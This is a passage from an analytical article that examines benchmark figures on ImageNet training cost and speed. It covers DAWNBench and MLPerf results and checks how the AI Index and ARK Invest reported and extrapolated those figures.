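| Change | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software | 12.4 hours | 8.9 hours | 1.4 |
| fast.ai's methods | 8.9 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.5 |
| Further improvements | 3.5 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.3 |
| Lower hourly price | $6.60 | $4.60 | 1.4 |

The factors multiply to give the full 6.5-fold fall. The third row is based on the assumption that the September entry used fast.ai's methods, which isn't stated in Stanford's table. A second TPU entry from that month, which had the same version of TensorFlow and presumably used the ordinary training recipe, took 5 hours 53 minutes and cost $27.00.

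Published prices support the hourly rates implied by the entries. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* quotes $6.50 an hour in February 2018, and a later Google Cloud price list gives $4.50. The remaining ten cents in the implied rates presumably paid for the small computer that controls the chip.

In a few entries, a low hourly price accounted for nearly all of the saving. Microsoft's machine finished only two minutes sooner than GE Healthcare's run on Amazon but cost less than half as much. Its implied rate was $12.24 an hour, which Cloudmaven's *Compute power in the cloud* lists for a Microsoft machine with four V100s, but this one had eight. The low rate may have been an introductory discount or a mistake in the entry. Lambda's run took over twelve hours on four gaming cards but cost only $19.00, because the cards rented for $1.50 an hour in total.

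### The $25 bill

Fast.ai estimated that its April 2018 run cost about $25, not $72.40. The team had rented spare capacity on Amazon's spot market. Cloudmaven gives the spot price of the eight-V100 machine as $7.47 an hour, compared with $24.48 on demand, so three hours would cost about $22. Howard objected to DAWNBench's ban on spot prices because, he said, they were quite stable in practice and spot machines were the recommended way to train models of this kind.

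Howard has a point about what a careful customer would pay, but measuring a decline requires the same kind of price at both ends. Google's discount for machines that it may reclaim at short notice brought the 3.5-hour TPU run down to $7.50 in June 2018, almost the same as Alibaba's winning price in March 2020. Compared with the $1,112.64 on-demand baseline, that would have been a 148-fold fall in eight months, but much of it would have come only from switching from on-demand to discounted prices.

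### Paying for speed

Teams that ran the same job on different numbers of machines show what extra speed cost:

| Team | Machines | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast.ai and DIUx, Sep 2018 | 4 | 29 min 43 s | $48.48 |
| fast.ai and DIUx, Sep 2018 | 8 | 18 min 53 s | $61.63 |
| fast.ai and DIUx, Sep 2018 | 16 | 18 min 6 s | $118.07 |
| Alibaba, Mar 2020 | 1 | 21 min 38 s | $7.43 |
| Alibaba, Mar 2020 | 16 | 2 min 38 s | $14.42 |

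Alibaba's sixteen machines were 8.2 times as fast as one, so each did about half as much useful work per hour and the cost nearly doubled. In the fast.ai and DIUx runs, going from eight machines to sixteen saved 47 seconds and added $56, though the sixteen-machine run used a different version of the software, which may explain some of the difference. The work didn't divide perfectly among the machines in these entries. The slide deck assumes that it does when it argues that cloud customers who pay by the second can get a result sooner for the same money, since 600 GPUs for 16 minutes cost as much as one GPU for a week.

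Faster training also uses more electricity. Firmus, a data-centre company, reports that a recent ResNet-50 run used 1.69 kilowatt-hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, while a run on 64 used 2.37, or 40% more.

By 2020, a customer no longer had to choose between a fast run and a cheap one. Alibaba's $14.42 run was the fastest DAWNBench ever recorded and the third cheapest.

### What the bill leaves out

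The sixteen-machine team spent "100k of AWS credits" to reach its $118.07 run, using what the slides call "graduate student descent", the field's joking term for tuning by trial and error. If that means $100,000, the search cost about 850 times as much as the run it produced. This complicates Howard's claim that clever methods matter more than big computers, because it took a great deal of computing to find a recipe that is cheap to repeat.

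The official bill also excludes staff time. The team spent weeks on calls with Amazon to get permission to rent enough machines, and its engineers wrote their own software to start and monitor them. Loading the photographs onto a new machine added ten minutes the first time, which for sixteen machines at the on-demand price costs $65, more than half of the official bill. The photographs came already labelled, so the cost of collecting and sorting them isn't counted either.

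### An estimate for 2026

DAWNBench has closed, so any later figure on the same basis is an estimate. The simplest is the cost of Alibaba's run at current prices. The run used eight V100s for 0.36 hours, or 2.9 GPU-hours, and Google Cloud now lists the V100 at $2.48 an hour. That comes to $7.15 before the cost of the host machine, almost the same as in 2020.

Newer chips can do the job with less tuning. Lenovo Press (2024) reports an MLPerf time of 13.4 minutes for ResNet-50 on one server with eight H100s. MLPerf's target is almost the same as DAWNBench's: Lambda's rerun finished at 75.92% top-1 and 93.02% top-5. The Lenovo run comes to 1.79 GPU-hours, so its cost depends on the rent:

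- at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour: $3.57
- at an assumed $3: $5.36
- at an assumed $6: $10.72

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the B200, a newer and faster chip than the H100, at $10.58 an hour, with rates due for revision in October 2026. Even at that price, the H100 run would cost only $19. A reasonable central estimate of its cost in 2026 is about $5, and the run would cost less than Alibaba's $7.43 if an H100 rents for less than $4.16 an hour.

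That would be a small improvement for six years, but MLPerf's stricter rules exclude tricks such as training on small images. A team that used those tricks on H100s should be able to train a model for well under $5. A higher accuracy target raises the cost. MosaicML's *Train ResNet-50 on AWS* gives $14.77 for a 27-minute run to 76.6% top-1 accuracy on eight A100s, the generation between the V100 and the H100.

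At these prices, preparation can cost more than training. MLPerf allows 20 untimed minutes for preparation, which would cost $8 on eight H100s at $3 per GPU-hour.

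## How the AI Index and ARK Invest used the figures

The AI Index and ARK Invest brought these benchmark results to readers outside the field. The AI Index, an annual Stanford University report of statistics on artificial intelligence, mostly used the figures to describe recent progress. ARK Invest, an American asset manager that publishes research on the technologies it invests in, used them to make forecasts.

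The AI Index covered ImageNet training in four editions and repeatedly changed its data sources. The last column shows what those sources support.

| Edition | Reported fall | Source of the figures | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, time | 1 hour to about 4 minutes | Five research papers | Correct |
| 2019, time | 3 hours (Oct 2017) to 88 seconds | DAWNBench, then MLPerf | 10 days (Oct 2017) to 77 seconds |
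| 2019, cost | $2,323 to about $12 | DAWNBench | Correct, but a cheaper 2017 entry cost $1,112.64 |
| 2021, time | 6.2 minutes to 47 seconds | MLPerf | 6.2 minutes to 28 seconds |
| 2021, cost | About $1,100 to $7.43 | DAWNBench | Correct |
| 2022, time | 6.2 minutes to 13.8 seconds | MLPerf | Correct |
| 2022, cost | $1,112.6 to $4.59, "a factor of 223" | DAWNBench, then one researcher's figure | A factor of 242 |

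### Training times in the AI Index

The AI Index (2018) took its training times from research papers. The first was Facebook's one-hour run of June 2017, and the last was a 3.7-minute run of November 2018 by the Sony team that later reached 122 seconds. The speedup between the two was 16-fold. Using Google's 2.2-minute run, published the same month, would have made it 27-fold.

The AI Index presented the measure as a proxy for how quickly well-resourced organisations could train large networks, and attributed the faster training to spending on hardware as well as better algorithms. This was a fair reading, since Tencent's 6.6-minute run, also in the series, was nine times faster than Facebook's but used eight times as many GPUs.

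The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) switched to DAWNBench and got both the start and the end of the decline wrong. It gave the starting point as about three hours in October 2017, but DAWNBench's entries from that month took 10 and 13 days, and the report's own page on costs mentions the 13-day run. The three-hour figure probably comes from fast.ai's run of 2 hours 57 minutes, from April 2018.

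The AI Index's figure of 88 seconds is a misreading of an MLPerf result. Kumar and colleagues list Google's official 2019 time as 76.9 seconds, or 1.28 minutes, which the AI Index printed as 1 minute and 28 seconds. Using the correct time, the speedup over fast.ai's run is 138-fold in 15 months. The speedup over the ten-day run is more than 11,000-fold, but it also reflects a smaller network and a move from one server to 1,024 chips.

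Combining DAWNBench and MLPerf results was less harmful than these two errors. The AI Index disclosed in a note that the last point used top-1 accuracy and the others used top-5. The two targets are about equally hard for ResNet-50 to reach. insideHPC's *Google Cloud and NVIDIA Set New Training Records on MLPerf v0.6 Benchmark* (2019) reports that Google achieved its result on Cloud TPU v3 Pods, so the result also belonged in a chart about public clouds.

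The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), which used only MLPerf for training times, makes the same mistake. It gives the July 2020 record as 47 seconds. Kumar and colleagues report Google's times in that round as 0.48 minutes with TensorFlow and 0.47 minutes with JAX, a newer Google framework, so the record was about 28 seconds. They also report that the TensorFlow run was 2.67 times as fast as the 2019 entry, which took 76.9 seconds, and that works out to 28.8 seconds.

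This error matters for anyone asking what the extra chips achieved. Multiplying the chips in each record run by its minutes gives:

- 2018: 640 × 6.2 = 3,968 chip-minutes
- 2020, at 47 seconds: 4,096 × 0.78 = 3,209 chip-minutes
- 2020, at 0.47 minutes: 4,096 × 0.47 = 1,925 chip-minutes

The chip time for a training run fell by half over two years according to the correct figure, rather than by only a fifth as the printed figure implies, although the type of chip and the accuracy target also changed.

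The AI Index argued that faster training lets researchers try more ideas, and riskier ones, because they wait seconds for a result instead of hours. This is plausible for the fall from days to minutes but doubtful for the fall from minutes to seconds, because MLPerf times exclude startup, which took 8.3 minutes with TensorFlow and 2.2 minutes with JAX on Google's 4,096-chip machine.

The training times in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) are correct and amount to a 27-fold speedup since 2018. The online summary by the AI Index (2022) gives the reduction in training time as 94.4%, but the same times give 96.3%.

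Image classification improved more than any other MLPerf task. The others improved by 1.2-fold to 22-fold, partly because MLPerf had added some of them only recently. In 2018 the AI Index wrote that progress on ImageNet correlates with faster training in other applications. Training did get faster on the other tasks, but ImageNet was a poor guide to how much.

### Costs in the AI Index

The 2019 edition of the AI Index measured the fall in cost from the more expensive of the two October 2017 entries, which gives a 184-fold drop in eleven months. The 2021 edition started from the cheaper entry and reported a fall of about 150-fold to $7.43, which matches DAWNBench's published prices. The AI Index attributed the fall to better algorithms and cheaper cloud computing, but cheaper cloud computing contributed little, since the hourly rate for eight V100s barely fell.

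The factor of 223 reported in 2022 doesn't match the prices beside it. Dividing $1,112.64 by $4.59 gives 242. A factor of 223 would fit a final price of $4.99, so perhaps someone revised the price late and left the old ratio in the text.

The $4.59 also deserves more caution than the earlier prices. MLPerf publishes no costs, although the main text of the AI Index describes the series as the lowest cost on MLPerf. According to the appendix, the figures came from DAWNBench until it closed, and then Deepak Narayanan, one of DAWNBench's designers, compiled the cost of the latest MLPerf entries by hand. The appendix doesn't give the machine or the hourly rate, so outsiders can't check the amount as they can check a DAWNBench entry. It is believable, though, because it is close to what the job would cost on an H100 server today.

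The 2022 edition presented the record training times and the record low costs together as evidence that AI was becoming faster and more affordable. Both sets of figures are correct, but they come from different runs, and a reader could easily conclude that the fastest run cost a few dollars. Google's 28-second run in 2020 used 32 chip-hours, which even at an assumed $1 per chip-hour would have cost more than four times Alibaba's $7.43.

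Most of the 242-fold fall in the lowest price came between 2017 and 2018, when it dropped 88-fold, from $1,112.64 to $12.60. Over the next three years it fell a further 2.7-fold.

### ARK's argument

In May 2020, ARK Invest published *The Cost of AI Training is Improving*, claiming in the headline that the improvement was 50 times the speed of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The analyst James Wang wrote that training a network like ResNet-50 on a public cloud had cost about $1,000 in 2017 and about $10 in 2019, a tenfold fall every year. At that rate, it would cost $1 by the end of 2020. The cost of classifying a billion images with a trained network had fallen even faster, from $10,000 to three cents.

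Wang argued that falling costs gave companies a reason to keep buying more computing power. Wang saw the very steep decline as a sign that AI was a young technology with decades of growth ahead, because transistor counts had doubled every year in the first decade of Moore's law, twice the later pace. ARK expected the stock market value created by AI to rise from about $1 trillion to $30 trillion by 2037.

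Wang's two prices are roughly right, but the dates are misleading. The lowest price at the end of 2019 was still Google's $12.60, from fifteen months earlier in September 2018. The hundredfold fall that ARK spread over two years had therefore happened in less than one year.

The "50x" probably comes from dividing the two changes. Training cost had improved 100-fold in two years, Moore's law gives a twofold improvement in the same time, and 100 ÷ 2 = 50. This isn't a ratio of speeds, because it depends on how long the comparison runs. If both trends continued for another two years, the improvements would be 10,000-fold and fourfold, and the same method would give "2,500x". Counting doublings avoids the problem:

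$$\frac{\log_2 100}{\log_2 2} \approx \frac{6.6}{1} = 6.6$$

Training cost was halving 6.6 times as often as Moore's law predicts, or about every 3.6 months. The article is also inconsistent in its comparisons with Moore's law. It describes tenfold annual growth in the computing used for AI as five times the rate of Moore's law, but describes a tenfold annual fall in cost, which is the same rate of change, as fifty times.

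### Sixteenfold from hardware, eightfold from software

ARK divided the improvement into a 16-fold gain from hardware and an 8-fold gain from software. VentureBeat's *AI training costs dropped 100-fold between 2017 and 2019* describes the two charts behind this: one compares Nvidia's K80 with its V100, and the other follows the V100 from 2018 to 2019. ARK credited DAWNBench for both, and two ratios of training times in Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training* come very close:

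- K80 machine, October 2017, to V100 machine, January 2018: 244 hours ÷ 14.6 hours = 16.7
- V100 machine, January 2018 to February 2019: 14.6 hours ÷ 1.74 hours = 8.4

If these are ARK's comparisons, the eightfold software gain is sound because the machine and its price stayed the same, but the 16.7-fold hardware gain is not, because the K80 run used different software and trained a larger network, ResNet-152. Adjusting for the larger network alone reduces the hardware gain to about 5.6-fold.

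The gain in speed overstates the saving, because the V100 machine rented for 3.4 times the list price of the K80 machine. The hardware gain per dollar was nearer 1.6-fold. ARK pointed out that Amazon hadn't cut the price of its V100 machines since 2017 and that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had tripled in price over three generations, but it treated this as a curiosity and didn't reduce the 16-fold gain to account for it. The run that brought the cost near $10 used a Google chip that appears in neither comparison.

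### What happened to the $1 forecast

ARK's forecast did not come true. Alibaba's $7.43 entry was already DAWNBench's lowest price when ARK published two months later, and the AI Index's figure for the following year was $4.59. DAWNBench had closed by then, so nobody had much reason to enter a cheaper run, and a customer could have paid less than the official price. But even a 70% spot-market discount, about what Amazon offered on its V100 machines, would have reduced Alibaba's bill only to about $2.20.

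ARK had enough data to see the slowdown. From September 2018 to March 2020, the lowest price fell 1.7-fold, a halving roughly every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law. The tenfold annual rate was an average dominated by 2018, when entrants made one-time savings such as switching to a smaller network.

ARK's later report, *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators* (Downing, 2022), looked at the price of chips instead of the price of a training run. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Downing estimated that the cost of AI computing power, including electricity and cooling, falls by 37.5% with each doubling, or 48% a year since 2014. In 2020 ARK had projected a faster fall of 90% a year, but that rate included software, so the two aren't directly comparable.

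Downing's figure of 48% a year depends heavily on one chip, Nvidia's H100. In the estimates, the H100 has 15 times the performance of its predecessor, the A100, partly because it can calculate with only eight bits per number. Without the H100, the same table gives a fall of 38% a year from 2014 to 2020. The computing power of one K80 cost about $11,000 in 2014 and $59 in 2022. The forecast price for 2030 is five cents, which would require a faster fall of 59% a year.

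More recent evidence suggests a slower decline. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of a given level of performance falls by 30% a year, about the rate that Downing attributes to Moore's law.

### Less computation is not the same as lower cost

VentureBeat reported that ARK's findings seemed to agree with, and even derive from, *AI and Efficiency* (2020) by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. But that analysis measured something else and found a much slower rate. ARK's article credits an earlier OpenAI study, and only for the growth in computing power.

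Hernandez and Brown trained a series of networks, mostly using publicly available code, to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed. AlexNet had won the 2012 ImageNet competition and set off the boom in deep learning. By 2019 the most efficient of the later networks needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, a halving about every 16 months. At the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, the halving time was 17 months.

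This is algorithmic efficiency, which excludes anything that makes an operation faster or cheaper. Half precision and lower rental prices, for example, reduce the cost of training but not the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown make the same distinction, noting that dollar cost also reflects better hardware, fuller use of it and changes in cloud services.

The DAWNBench prices show how much the two measures can differ. The lowest price for training ResNet-50 fell 48-fold between January 2018 and March 2020. If the computation required had halved every 17 months, the long-run average, that would account for a factor of 2.9 over those 26 months, leaving a factor of about 17 for faster chip use and lower rents. The true split was probably more even, because fast.ai's methods alone cut computation faster than that average.

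Over longer periods the algorithmic part looks more important. Between 2012 and 2019, Moore's law would have made the same computation 11 times cheaper, while better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown point out that the two gains multiply. Together they would make that accuracy about 480 times cheaper to reach, with the cost halving about every nine months. ARK's figures imply a much faster decline, with the cost halving every 3.6 months.

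OpenAI found faster gains on other tasks. The Transformer, a translation network, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training computation, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go one year later with an eighth of the computation. These are single comparisons over short periods, in areas where researchers had just made a breakthrough, so they probably overstate the usual pace. Hernandez and Brown didn't know how well their trend would generalise. They also counted only the final training run, as DAWNBench did, and didn't try to measure the progress that AlexNet itself represented.

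### Why the largest models kept getting dearer

While the price of training an ImageNet model was falling sharply, developers were spending more and more on their biggest systems. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates the computing cost of the final training run for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. That cost grew by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. Any single estimate could be several times too high or too low, but errors of that size matter little when costs grow this fast. At that rate, the cost rises 100-fold in four years, whereas the AI Index's ImageNet price fell 242-fold in the four years from 2017.

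OpenAI spent $12 million training its language model GPT-3, according to VentureBeat, which is 1.6 million times what Alibaba's ImageNet run cost in 2020. The AI Index also tracks carbon emissions from training, which rose from 0.01 tons for AlexNet in 2012 to 588 tons for GPT-3 in 2020 and 8,930 tons for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

The two trends are compatible because the cost of training is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each. DAWNBench fixed the accuracy, so entrants could use every improvement to reduce the cost. Developers of frontier models have no fixed target, and when computing gets cheaper, they have generally chosen to train larger models on more data. If hardware gets 30% cheaper each year while spending grows 3.2-fold, the computation in a run must be growing about 4.5-fold a year (3.2 ÷ 0.7).

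Hernandez and Brown describe the two trends as stages of the same process. A new ability usually takes a great deal of computation the first time, and researchers then find ways to reproduce it with less. By 2017 image classification at ResNet-50's level was well into the second stage. Frontier developers return to the first stage each time they attempt something new, and ARK relied on this in its own argument that falling costs would make companies buy more computing power rather than spend less on it.
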